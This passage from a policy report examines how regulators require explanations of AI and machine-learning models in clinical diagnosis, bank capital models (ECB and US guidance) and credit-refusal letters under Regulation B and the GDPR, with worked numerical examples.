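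A randomised trial of the pneumonia model might also have revealed the problem, but only after doctors had used it on patients. The comparison with paracetamol is weaker than it looks because the evidence for a drug usually comes from randomised trials, while developers often test AI models on old records. An AI model's performance can also depend on the brand of X-ray machine a hospital uses, which doesn't affect how well a drug works.

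Another reply is that validation measures how software performs across a group of patients. A radiologist who knows that the software detects 90% of collapsed lungs still has to decide whether to believe it about the patient in front of her. Supporters of explanation say that seeing the software's reasons would help her recognise when it is wrong. Rudin (2019), in *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions*, proposes avoiding unfaithful explanations by using models that people can read directly. This is feasible for a risk score with a dozen inputs, but much harder for software that analyses X-rays.

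Ghassemi and colleagues still see a use for explanation in finding faults and auditing how a system behaves across many cases. Performance in realistic conditions should carry the most weight in approval, since it measures what patients care about. Explanations are most valuable earlier, when they suggest which tests to run. Experiments are needed to find out whether they help a doctor with an individual patient.

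### Experiments with clinicians

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a biased model. They recruited 457 hospital clinicians in the United States, including physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Each read written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely the patients were to have pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. Some cases came with predictions from a standard AI model, and others with predictions from one the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to predict pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. The researchers randomly assigned clinicians to see the predictions alone or with heat maps, which could reveal that a model relied on irrelevant parts of the patient's X-ray.

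| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy from 73.0% without AI |
|---|---|
| Standard model, no explanation | +2.9 percentage points |
| Standard model with explanation | +4.4 points |
| Biased model, no explanation | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanation | −9.1 points |

The heat maps recovered about 2.3 of the 11.3 points lost to the biased model. The 95% interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the heat maps may have helped modestly or not at all, but heat maps of this kind would not have solved the problem. However, the clinicians worked online with written cases and might be more careful with a real patient. Most also did not know that AI models could be biased in this way.

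Better explanations may help doctors more. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) asked 76 dermatologists to assess 16 skin images. Their AI system explained its diagnoses using the features that dermatologists look for. The dermatologists were 2.8 percentage points more accurate with it than with an AI system that gave no explanations. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2025) found a larger effect in 2,020 assessments by radiologists, where step-by-step written reasoning improved accuracy by 7.2% over the model's diagnosis alone.

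Both of these results are averages. If a model is usually right, a persuasive explanation can raise average accuracy just by making doctors agree with the model more often, but it would do harm when the model is wrong. To judge whether an explanation works as a safeguard, researchers have to look separately at the cases the model got wrong, as Jabbour and colleagues did.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of such mistakes in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six cases with advice from a language model. For half of the doctors, the advice on three of the cases contained deliberate errors. Those doctors scored 73.3% on average, against 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. All the doctors had taken a course on using AI, which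 included evaluating its output critically. The study did not compare advice with and without explanations, so it shows only that fluent but wrong advice can mislead doctors who have had some training.

These experiments matter for the decision support exemption, which relies on a doctor's review instead of the FDA's. They are less worrying for something like the blood pressure tool, because a doctor can look up the guideline and compare it with what she knows about the patient. A heat map gives her no such source to check. The experiments are a stronger argument against exempting a tool that runs on an opaque model and supplies only a summary of its general approach. The 2026 revision made it easier for developers to argue that such a summary is enough.

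## When bank supervisors permit machine learning in capital models

The FDA can test an X-ray tool against a few hundred confirmed diagnoses. Bank supervisors have less evidence when they judge the models that determine how much *capital* a bank must hold. Capital is the money, mostly from shareholders and past profits, that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. It has to last through a severe recession, and a bank's records may cover only one or two. The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, therefore wants to know why a model gives its results as well as how accurate they have been. American regulators have recently moved toward asking for less explanation.

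### Why a bank gains from an optimistic model

The riskier a bank's loans, the more capital it must hold. Under the *standardised approach*, regulators decide how risky each type of loan is. Under the *internal ratings-based approach*, the bank estimates the risk with its own models. According to an ECB press release (2025), the banks the ECB supervises use internal models for about 60% of their credit risk.

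The main estimate is the *probability of default* (PD), the chance that a borrower will default within a year. Many banks also estimate *loss given default* (LGD), the share of the loan they would then lose. A formula from the Basel Committee converts these into capital. For each euro of a mortgage, the bank needs

K = LGD × [N((G(PD) + √0.15 × G(0.999)) / √0.85) − PD]

N is the cumulative normal distribution and G is its inverse. The term that begins with N estimates the share of borrowers who would default in a year so bad that only one in a thousand is worse. Subtracting PD leaves out ordinary losses, which the bank should cover in other ways.

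Suppose a bank has lent €10 billion in mortgages and would lose 20% of any loan that defaulted. If every borrower has a PD of 1%, the formula requires about €200 million of capital, before any extra buffers. If the bank's model puts the PD at 0.8%, the requirement falls to about €173 million. The bank can use the other €27 million to support more lending or pay it to shareholders. If the true PD was 1%, outsiders may not find out until a recession.

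If analysts build thirty reasonable models and managers prefer the ones that require less capital, the bank will probably end up with a model that understates risk, even if nobody cheats.

Regulators have tried to weaken the incentive to underestimate risk. Under the *use test*, banks must use their ratings in lending decisions, so a bank that underestimates risk should lose money by charging borrowers too little. The latest Basel rules withdrew some modelling options and set minimum values for certain estimates. They also added an *output floor*, which will eventually stop a bank's models from reducing its total risk-weighted assets, the basis for its capital requirement, below 72.5% of the standardised figure.

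### How the ECB grants or refuses permission

EU law requires the ECB to grant permission when a bank's model meets the conditions in the Capital Requirements Regulation. The ECB therefore can't refuse a model just because it uses machine learning, and must find that the model fails one of those conditions. ECB (2026), the current guide to internal models, sets out how the ECB interprets the conditions. The guide cannot add to the law, and a bank may depart from the best practice it describes if the bank complies in some other way. The section on machine learning dates from July 2025 and remains in the June 2026 version.

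A bank must meet many of the requirements before it applies. Management Solutions' *Updates to the supervisory guides on internal models (EGIM, EGAM and EGMA)* (2026), a consultancy's summary, lists three years of prior use among the conditions for approval of the ratings-based approach. The bank can submit only models whose known faults it has corrected, and its senior managers must understand and approve them.

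The ECB then investigates the model. If another company built it, the ECB expects the bank's contract to give supervisors full and timely access to the information they need, including details of how the model was developed. A notified body under the AI Act, by contrast, can ask for a model's parameters only as a last resort.

When the ECB approves a model, it can also suspend all or part of the approval until the bank meets a condition, limit how the bank applies the model, or set a deadline for correcting a weakness. A limitation might require the bank to add a margin to its estimates. Once it has permission, the bank should normally start using the model within three months. A bank that does not get permission has to keep using an older approved model or the standardised approach.

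Replacing a traditional model with one based mostly on machine learning generally counts as a material change, so the bank needs permission again. At least one bank, Italy's Intesa Sanpaolo, has used machine learning to calculate capital for credit risk, according to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues.

A bank may use the same model to calculate capital and to decide who gets a loan. Banking law requires the bank to get the ECB's permission before using the model to calculate capital, but under the AI Act the bank itself will assess a model that scores individual applicants. Outside checks are therefore stricter on whether the model protects the bank than on whether it treats applicants fairly.

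### What the ECB expects of machine learning

The ECB uses "machine learning" loosely, for models that have many parameters, can represent highly non-linear relationships or may need large amounts of data. It excludes linear and logistic regression, the traditional methods for credit scoring. Its expectations are proportionate to a model's role, so a model that only helps to clean data or check another model gets less scrutiny than one that produces the ratings.

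The ECB expects a bank to justify its model's added complexity by weighing it against the improvement in performance and any benefit to its decisions or risk management, and to avoid unnecessary complexity. Each risk driver, meaning an input such as income or missed payments, should also make economic sense. If a model assigns a higher default risk to customers who log in to their accounts at night, for example, the bank has to suggest a plausible reason for the link and consider whether it will still apply in five years. A bank that uses many drivers needs a stronger justification and should consult staff who know the business.

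The regulation requires risk estimates to be "plausible and intuitive". When the relationship between a model's inputs and outputs is not straightforward, the ECB expects the bank to use explanation methods to help show that the estimates meet this requirement. These methods should show how much each driver contributes across all predictions, how the output changes with each driver, and how much the key drivers contributed to any single prediction.

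This requirement may exclude some good models. Dutch supervisors noted in a 2024 report, cited by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, that AI can produce unintuitive results that are better estimates than those of traditional models. The argument for the requirement is that an unintuitive pattern may also be due to chance, and a supervisor often can't wait for enough defaults to find out which it is.

Different groups need different explanations. The ECB leaves banks to work out what each group needs, and the table shows one plausible answer.

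| Audience | What the explanation should cover | What they can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | How predicted risk changes as each driver changes | Correct a relationship that makes no sense |
| Validators | Where predictions and actual defaults differ, and why | Challenge the design or ask for a simpler one |
| Loan officers | Which drivers determined this borrower's rating | Override the rating |
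| Senior managers | The main drivers, the weaknesses and how complex the model is | Restrict the model's use or refuse to adopt it |
| Auditors | How the bank chose and checked its explanation methods | Report a control that doesn't work |

At a minimum, explanations should be "robust, accurate and actionable", where actionable means that the person can act on them. Suppose a borrower gets a poor rating because her income fell by half. A loan officer who can see this, and who knows that she is on parental leave and has a job to return to, can consider overriding the rating and record the reason. The ECB expects the bank to treat frequent overrides as a strong reason to question the model's design.

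Someone outside the development team should be able to rebuild the model. The bank has to record the settings its developers chose and, where training involves chance, the seeds used to generate the random numbers. For some methods it also has to record the exact order of the training data, because a different order would produce a different model. An ECB inspector could then check that the documented model is the one in use. Like the technical description that the FDA asks for, these records would not show her why the model works.

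#### Validation

People who did not build the model must validate it before its first use and then every year. Large and complex banks should put validators and developers in separate units that report to different senior managers. Other banks may also need stronger separation if they use machine learning extensively. The validators test the model on loans outside the training data, including loans from a different period. They also check how much the results change with different settings or another random start, and whether the model's complexity is justified.

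The validators must also review the explanation methods at least once a year. The bank must document the weaknesses of these methods, which matters most when the explanation comes from a second model. These requirements go further than the checks Buscemi and colleagues proposed for the AI Act, because a provider could pass those checks with a readable but inaccurate chart. But the ECB does not specify how validators should establish that an explanation is accurate, which is difficult when nobody knows the right explanation.

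#### Models that keep learning

The ECB allows a model to update itself after approval if the bank can justify this and monitors the changes. The bank must prevent any material change from taking effect automatically, and watch for small updates that add up to a material change. This puts the ECB between EASA, which wants networks frozen, and the AI Act, which allows continued learning with safeguards.

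### A small improvement that the bank must justify

Suppose the bank with €10 billion of mortgages already has approval for a logistic regression with 12 risk drivers. Its analysts want to replace it with a model that combines 600 decision trees and uses 90 drivers. They test both models on 40,000 loans that were not used to build either model, of which 400 defaulted within a year. Real rating systems have more grades, but to keep the arithmetic simple, each model here divides the loans into a safer half and a riskier half.

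| | Regression | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| Defaults in the riskier half | 320 of 400 (80%) | 336 of 400 (84%) |
| PD of the safer half | 0.40% | 0.32% |
| PD of the riskier half | 1.60% | 1.68% |
| Minimum capital | €189 million | €186 million |

The average PD is 1% under both models, but the bank needs nearly €4 million less capital with the trees. In the Basel formula, capital rises quickly at first as PD increases, then more slowly. Lowering the PD of the safer half from 0.40% to 0.32% therefore reduces capital by more than raising the PD of the riskier half from 1.60% to 1.68% increases it. A model that separates safer from riskier borrowers more sharply reduces the bank's capital even if it predicts the same number of defaults. The reduction is fair if the borrowers' risks really differ that much.

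The validators would first check whether the improvement is real. Suppose the models disagree about 60 of the defaulted loans. The trees alone put 38 of these in the riskier half, and the regression alone puts the other 22 there. If the models were equally good, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the trees a little under 3% of the time. The improvement is probably real, but it could be anything from almost nothing to about eight percentage points.

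They would also check which loans the bank used to calculate the PDs, because a flexible model can fit its training data too closely. Suppose the trees put 95% of defaults in the riskier half of the loans used to train them. PDs calculated from those loans would be 0.1% and 1.9%, and the capital requirement would fall to about €170 million, €15 million less than the test data support. The ECB warns of this distortion, in which borrowers who look safe get PDs that are too low and those who look risky get PDs that are too high.

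Even a real improvement may not be worth its cost. If capital costs the bank 10% a year, needing €4 million less of it saves about €400,000 a year. The bank would have to weigh that saving against the cost of more demanding validation, deeper audits and staff training. It could also count benefits outside the capital calculation, such as better lending decisions, if it can show them.

The validators should then ask where the improvement comes from. Suppose feature attributions suggest that most of it comes from one combination of drivers, because a falling bank balance matters far more for borrowers who already have large debts. This makes economic sense, and the bank could add the combination to the regression as a thirteenth driver. If the new regression put 330 of the 400 defaults in the riskier half, the trees would put only six more there, and the bank would struggle to justify the other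 drivers. International guidance for insurance supervisors, summarised by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, suggests that firms could use complex systems only to challenge and refine traditional models in this way.

If the regression could not match the trees' performance, and the variables that most influenced the trees' predictions made sense, the bank would have a reasonable case for using the trees. The ECB has not set a minimum improvement, so the outcome would depend on the supervisor's judgement.

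### The lighter American guidance

On 17 April 2026, the three US federal bank regulators replaced their main guidance on models, SR 11-7, which dated from 2011. The Federal Reserve issued the new guidance, SR 26-2, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, jointly with the OCC, which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. It covers models for many purposes, including lending and capital, and is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

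The regulators still recommend *effective challenge*, meaning critical analysis by objective experts with enough knowledge to find faults, enough independence to report them and enough standing to get the model changed. Reviewers also assess a model's *conceptual soundness*, which covers its design, assumptions, data and developmental testing. They can examine the theory underlying some models, but the regulators say that interpretability measures or a comparison with other models may be more practical for others.

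In the United States, explanation is therefore one option among several. A validator there might support the conceptual soundness of the 600 decision trees mainly by comparing them with other models, while one in the euro area would also have to show how the drivers affect the estimates. US regulators also judge validation more by its rigour than by where the validators sit in the organisation, whereas the ECB wants the largest banks to separate validators from developers.

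American guidance used to be more specific. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, when a model's conceptual soundness was hard to evaluate, the OCC's 2021 handbook for examiners called for a decision on whether the model was explainable enough for its use. The OCC withdrew that handbook and the 2011 text in *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the new guidance.

The new guidance is also not enforceable, and failure to follow it will not by itself lead to supervisory criticism. According to a footnote, regulators can still act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. An examiner who finds that nobody at a bank can explain its capital model would have to show such a violation or practice before acting.

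The American Banker opinion article *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* observes that the old guidance was designed to reduce the risk of using bad models, while the new guidance recognises the risk of not using models. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat called on regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder to criticise banks, because these could obstruct oversight of growing AI risks.

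SR 26-2 is only roughly comparable to the ECB's guide, because it gives general advice on managing models and does not govern permission to use a model to calculate capital requirements. American banks also have less to gain from an optimistic capital model, because the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 prevents large banks from using their own models to hold less capital than the generally applicable minimum.

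#### Generative AI and agents

SR 26-2 excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly, and leaves banks to decide on suitable controls. By June 2026, examiners had begun asking about AI in routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). In November, the OCC gave its examiners the sixteen-component framework, which applies mainly to the systems SR 26-2 excludes.

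The OCC suggests classifying these systems by the possible consequences of failure, how much authority the bank has given them and how closely people oversee them, rather than by technical sophistication. A simple program that can make payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. The ECB, by contrast, treats the use of machine learning as itself a reason for closer scrutiny. The law firm Morrison Foerster points out in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) that the OCC's framework does not set supervisory expectations for banks.

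In April, the OCC said the three regulators planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" about model risk in general and banks' use of AI in particular. By early December 2026, there was no sign that they had published it. The agencies left AI agents out of their guidance, but state attorneys general have urged Congress to move in the opposite direction, according to *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026).

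### Whether performance can make up for weak explanations

The ECB lets a bank justify a complex model by its better performance, but the bank must still explain the model. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would give performance more weight. Since explainability is a matter of degree, they suggest that supervisors demand more of it where mistakes would do more harm, and sometimes accept less than their usual standard from a model that performs much better than simpler ones.

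They would limit such waivers to models that fall only a little short on explainability and whose performance is "unambiguously and significantly better". In return, the bank would need safeguards, such as frequent tests of whether the model gives consistent results and automatic *circuit breakers* that stop it in extreme conditions. For high-impact uses, the bank would have to be ready to abandon the model quickly if a flaw appeared.

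Capital models are a harder case. As a compromise, the paper suggests allowing complex models only for certain types of loan, or subjecting them to a stricter output floor. A ban would be simpler, but it would discourage banks from developing models that might improve their risk management.

A floor could discourage them too. Suppose the standardised approach would require €240 million of capital for the mortgages in the example. A floor of 72.5% would be €174 million, which would have no effect because the bank already needs €186 million with decision trees. A floor of 80% would be €192 million, which is also more than the €189 million the bank needs with its old regression. The bank would then need €192 million with either model, so it would have no capital incentive to switch, although it might still want a better model for lending. The example is simplified, because the Basel floor applies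 to the whole bank, not to one group of loans.

#### When defaults are rare

A more serious objection is that banks often can't show that one model is much better than another. Suppose only 40 of the mortgages in the test had defaulted, and the two models disagreed about six of them. If the trees were right about four and the regression about two, the proportions would be similar to those in the larger test. But the trees would do at least that well by chance about a third of the time.

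Loans to large companies are harder still. Suppose a bank lends to 1,000 companies and none of them default this year. One model puts the average PD at 0.05% and another at 0.2%. If defaults were independent, a year without any would occur about 61% of the time under the first model and 14% of the time under the second. The result favours the first model but is far from ruling out the second. Yet the Basel formula for company loans would require more than twice as much capital under the second model. Ten years of records would help, but less than if defaults were independent, because companies tend to fail together in recessions.

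Data on mortgages and credit cards include many more defaults but don't cover any more recessions. During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments supported incomes and many banks let borrowers postpone payments, so fewer people defaulted than their lost earnings would suggest. A model trained on those years might learn that a sudden fall in income is fairly harmless. Testing it on other loans from the same years would seem to confirm this, just as more hospital records would have seemed to confirm that asthma protects people from pneumonia. A reviewer who could see how the model treated income would be much more likely to notice the mistake.

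Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest comparing a complex model with simpler ones across scenarios with very different inputs. This would show where the models disagree about a severe recession, but not which is right. They also note a contrary view from Canada's banking supervisor and a Canadian research institute that complex models may not always predict better than interpretable ones.

The proposed waiver would therefore let a bank provide evidence of performance instead of explanations, but that evidence is often scarce in the cases where a supervisor most needs to understand the model. The waiver is easiest to defend for consumer loans with thousands of defaults a year, and even there the bank should have data from at least one real downturn. For loans to large companies, requiring unambiguously better performance would probably rule out nearly every candidate model.

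The output floor is less vulnerable to this objection, because it limits the damage from a bad model without anyone having to prove that the model is good. But the protection is crude, since the floor does not rise when a bank chooses the riskier of two loans that the standardised approach treats alike. The ECB could not introduce an explainability waiver simply by revising its guide, because the EU regulation itself requires estimates to be plausible and intuitive.

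## The reasons a lender must give for refusing credit

The ECB wants banks to explain their credit models so that the banks stay solvent, but an applicant who is refused credit may need an explanation to correct a mistake, improve her chances next time or challenge the decision. American lenders have had to give reasons for refusals since the 1970s. In the European Union, the right to an explanation comes mainly from data protection law, and the EU's highest court set out what it includes only in February 2025. Normally no outside assessor reads the explanation before the applicant does. An examiner, authority or court may judge it later, often because she complained.

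### The American duty to give reasons

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits lenders from discriminating by race, sex, age and several other characteristics, and requires them to give reasons when they refuse credit. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. The lender can either state its reasons in that notice or tell the applicant that she has 60 days to ask for them.

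A lender must give specific reasons that indicate the main grounds for the refusal. According to the wording quoted in BankersOnline's *Reg B adverse action*, a lender cannot just cite its internal policies or say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. Those statements would be true of almost any refusal.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that writes Regulation B, gives more detail in its official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*. The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored. The lender cannot leave out any factor that was a principal reason, even if the applicant can't see its connection to credit, such as the age of her car. The CFPB sets no fixed number of reasons, but thinks more than four are unlikely to help. The lender does not have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant.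 For example, it can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that she had moved in too recently.

The lender's reasons are a limited local explanation. The applicant learns which inputs mattered most, but not how much each one mattered or what values would have been good enough.

Many lenders work from a checklist. The CFPB's main sample form, in *Appendix C to Part 1002*, lists 23 common reasons, with a space for others. The appendix warns that ticking the closest reason is not enough if the lender used a different factor. For example, a lender that counts only references from banks must write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references". An applicant who received the vaguer reason might get a reference from a finance company, which would not help her.

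Machine learning makes such mismatches more likely, because a model can use inputs that nobody considered when drafting the forms. Suppose a model lowers an applicant's score because her bank balance often falls close to zero just before payday. The nearest reason on the form might be "excessive obligations in relation to income", but she may have no debts.

### Checking the reasons against the model

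Suppose a lender's scorecard awards points for six factors and the lender approves anyone with at least 200. An applicant scores 175.

| Factor | Applicant | Average for applicants who barely passed | Average for all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 42 | 38 | 45 |
| Debt repayments as a share of income | 18 | 41 | 45 |
| Missed payments | 25 | 39 | 55 |
| Length of employment | 22 | 31 | 33 |
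| Length of credit history | 40 | 33 | 41 |
| Recent applications for credit | 28 | 20 | 26 |
| Total | 175 | 202 | 245 |

The CFPB's interpretation describes two ways to select the reasons. The lender can choose the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below people who barely passed. Her largest shortfalls by this method are debt repayments (23 points), missed payments (14) and length of employment (9). Or the lender can compare her with all applicants, which puts missed payments first (30), then debt repayments (27) and length of employment (11). Both methods give the same three reasons, in a different order. The lender may use either method, or any other that produces substantially similar results.

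An examiner can check the stated reasons by rescoring a sample of refused applications with the scorecard and comparing the shortfalls with the letters. A letter that gave this applicant's short credit history as a reason would be wrong, because she did better on that factor than people who barely passed, and one that mentioned only her debts would leave out a principal reason.

The examiner also needs to know at what stage the lender refused the applicant. If the lender refused her under a rule that automatically excludes anyone who has declared bankruptcy, it must say so in its letter. If she passed the scorecard and a loan officer then turned her down, the reasons in the letter must come from the officer's review.

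A model made of 600 decision trees doesn't assign separate points to each factor, so the lender has to use an attribution method to rank the inputs, and different methods can produce different rankings. The interpretation does not explain how to tell whether a ranking is "substantially similar" to one based on points, so the examiner has to judge the method as well as the letter.

The CFPB was starting to do this when it published *Supervisory Highlights* (2025), a January 2025 report on examinations of lenders that used credit scoring models. *CFPB Highlights Fair Lending Risks in Advanced Credit Scoring Models* (2025), a post on the law firm blog Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, called the report the agency's clearest direction yet on several issues, including how lenders derive reasons for refusing credit from machine learning models.

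### The withdrawn circulars

The CFPB addressed complex models in two circulars, but it withdrew both on 12 May 2025, along with many other documents, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*.

The first, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), dealt with algorithms so complex that a lender cannot accurately identify its reasons for refusing someone. The CFPB said that complexity is no excuse. Regulation B leads to the same conclusion without the circular, because it requires specific and accurate reasons and makes no exception for complex models, so a lender must be able to find out why its model refused an applicant in order to write her a lawful letter.

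The second, Circular 2023-03 (reproduced in Justia, 2024), concerned the sample forms. Its main point, that lenders cannot simply tick the nearest reason, is also in Appendix C, which remains in force. But the circular went further on how specific a reason must be. If a lender cut someone's credit limit because of where she shopped, the CFPB thought "purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and that the lender might have to name the type of shop. Without the circular, a lender has a better argument that the broad label is enough, because lenders need not explain how or why a factor counted.

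The withdrawal therefore left the basic duty in place but made its limits less clear for models that use the most unusual data. Lenders may also have taken it as a sign of how keen the CFPB is to enforce the duty.

### The refused phone contract

The leading European case began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month. It relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK wanted to know how Dun & Bradstreet had arrived at her score.

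The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give this information to a woman identified as CK. The company went to court, arguing that it had a trade secret to protect and had already told her enough. Its explanation was that it gave "equal weighting" to certain socio-demographic data about her. In 2019, a federal court found that explanation insufficient.

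The company provided nothing more, and the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had done enough. CK sued again. The Vienna administrative court appointed an expert to work out what she should receive. The expert's list included her data, the mathematical formula, the value the formula gave her for each factor and the ranges of data that earned the same value. To let her check that this information was true, the expert would have added a list of scores calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

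The information Dun & Bradstreet had given CK, including a score, showed that her credit standing was very good, but she had been refused because an assessment found that she could not be relied on to pay €10 a month. The Vienna court saw clear signs that the explanation was false, and asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) what the GDPR required.

The GDPR right applies to decisions based solely on automated processing. According to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the CJEU held in the 2023 SCHUFA case that a credit agency's score itself counts as the decision if the agency's client "draws strongly" on it. The agency can therefore owe the explanation, even if it argues that it only supplies a number and its client makes the decision. In the United States, by contrast, lenders using the CFPB's sample letters tell applicants that the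 credit reporting agency played no part in the decision and cannot supply the reasons for it.

### What "meaningful information" must contain

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to produce the result. It had to be concise and easy to understand, and to make clear which of her data the company had used. The court reasoned that the GDPR lets people express their point of view on an automated decision and contest it, which they can't do effectively without understanding the reasons for it.

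The CJEU held that handing over the algorithm does not meet this standard, because neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be concise or intelligible enough. The company must still explain the decision even if its model is complicated. The court suggested that in a case like CK's, it might be enough to say how far different personal data would have changed the result, which amounts to a counterfactual explanation.

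The words "actually applied" make faithfulness a legal requirement. If the assessment that led to the refusal differed from the one Dun & Bradstreet had shown CK, the company had to explain the difference. Telling her that her data were weighted equally might have clearly explained a score other than the one that led to the refusal.

However, CK may not be able to tell whether an explanation is faithful. She can check her own data through the GDPR's general right of access, but checking the calculation may require the formula or other people's scores. In its ruling on secrets, the CJEU left checking the calculation largely to authorities and courts.

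### Trade secrets

Austrian law generally denied people access to information about themselves if it would reveal a company's trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket rule, because somebody has to weigh the interests in each case.

A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data must give the information to the data protection authority or court. That body then decides how much the applicant will see. It might tell her which factors lowered her score and by roughly how much, while keeping the exact formula confidential. The GDPR binds the authority's staff to professional secrecy.

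This division of labour is sensible, because a scoring company has a real interest in hiding its formula from competitors and most applicants would have little use for it. An authority with the right staff could run the formula and check whether it produces the score the company reported. But such a check takes time and expertise, and CK had been in dispute since before October 2019 over a contract worth €120 a year.

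### Fines and newer laws

Two German authorities have fined companies for failing to explain automated refusals of credit cards. Hamburg's data protection authority announced a €492,000 fine in September 2025 in its *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (HmbBfDI, 2025). The company had turned down several customers with good credit standing and had not adequately answered their requests for reasons. *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe* (datenschutz notizen) reports that it replied with boilerplate. Berlin's authority fined Deutsche Kreditbank €300,000 in 2023 for refusing to give a customer its reasons, according to GDPR Enforcement Tracker. These were fairly easy cases because the customers had received little or no explanation, whereas a detailed but wrong explanation would be much harder to catch.

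A revised EU directive on consumer credit has applied since 20 November 2026. According to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), it lets consumers ask for a clear explanation of a credit assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing, and for a person to review the decision. The directive covers any assessment that involves automated processing of personal data, so a lender can't avoid it by having a loan officer make the final decision. The directive will overlap with Article 86 of the AI Act.

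From 1 January 2027, a Colorado law will require banks to show customers all the data that AI used to refuse them a loan and let them correct errors, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). This list complements the federal letter because an applicant might find a mistake among 90 inputs that did not appear in the letter's four principal reasons, though she could not tell from the list alone whether the mistake affected the decision.

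The advocacy group Better Markets says the framework that the OCC, a federal regulator, gave its bank examiners in November ignores fair-lending risks when algorithms refuse credit without clear reasons (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants*, 2026). Regulation B applies regardless of what the framework covers. But applicants usually can't tell a true reason from a plausible but false one, so it matters a good deal whether examiners check the reasons lenders give.

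### One refusal in three forms

The lender with the scorecard could tell its applicant about the refusal in several ways. The table shows how well three of them meet the American and European tests, assuming the decision was fully automated.

| Form | What the letter says | Regulation B | GDPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare code | "Declined. Code 31: score below minimum." | Fails | Fails |
| Principal reasons | "Excessive obligations in relation to income. Delinquent credit obligations with others. Length of employment." | Passes | Probably incomplete |
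| Counterfactual | "We would have approved you if debt repayments had taken 25% of your income instead of 40%." | Fails on its own | May pass, depending on what else she knows |

The code fails the American test because Regulation B rules out a low score as a reason. It also fails the European test because the applicant cannot tell which of her data the lender used.

The list satisfies Regulation B because it names the three factors with the largest shortfalls by either of the CFPB's two methods. Under the GDPR, it identifies some of the data but hardly describes the procedure. It doesn't explain that the lender added up points for six factors, or whether the applicant's time in her job was too short or too long. A court might accept the list if the lender added a few sentences.

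The counterfactual is true if the lower repayments would have earned her 44 points instead of 18, for a total of 201. It is also the most useful of the three explanations to someone planning to apply again. But it breaks the American rule because it omits her missed payments, which were a principal reason for the refusal. In Europe, the CJEU's suggestion about varying the data supports this kind of explanation, but she would not learn from a sentence about debts alone that the lender also used her employment record.

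The lender also has some choice over which counterfactual to give. If a clean payment record would have earned her 55 points instead of 25, her total would have been 205. "We would have approved you if you had never missed a payment" is therefore also true. She can't change her past payments, but she may be able to show that the record is wrong. A letter that briefly described the scoring, listed the three reasons and gave both counterfactuals would probably satisfy both laws in less than a page.

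### What a correct explanation leaves unproved

If every word of that letter is true, the applicant knows why the scorecard gave her 175 points, but she has no evidence that people with 175 points are likely to default. The lender could write an equally accurate letter if it had set the points at random. According to SmarterArticles, three researchers in Germany have made the related point that the most popular explanation methods cannot show whether a decision was wrong.

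A lender's refusal letter can help an applicant find errors in her credit data. If the letter cites missed payments and she has never missed one, she can get a free copy of her credit report and dispute the entry. To find errors in the lender's model, someone has to compare its predictions with whether borrowers later repaid their loans.

Individual explanations are even less informative about fairness between groups. Suppose the lender refuses 300 of 1,000 applicants from one ethnic group and 450 of 1,000 from another. All 750 refusal letters give accurate reasons. Many of those sent to the second group cite length of employment, because more of its members do seasonal work. An examiner who read every letter would still need to know each applicant's ethnicity and how many people the lender had approved to see the gap.

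She would then have to ask whether the gap is justified. If a scorecard that left out length of employment predicted defaults equally well and refused only 360 people from the second group, then including length of employment was making it harder for that group to borrow without making lending safer. Lawyers call a scorecard like this a *less discriminatory alternative*.

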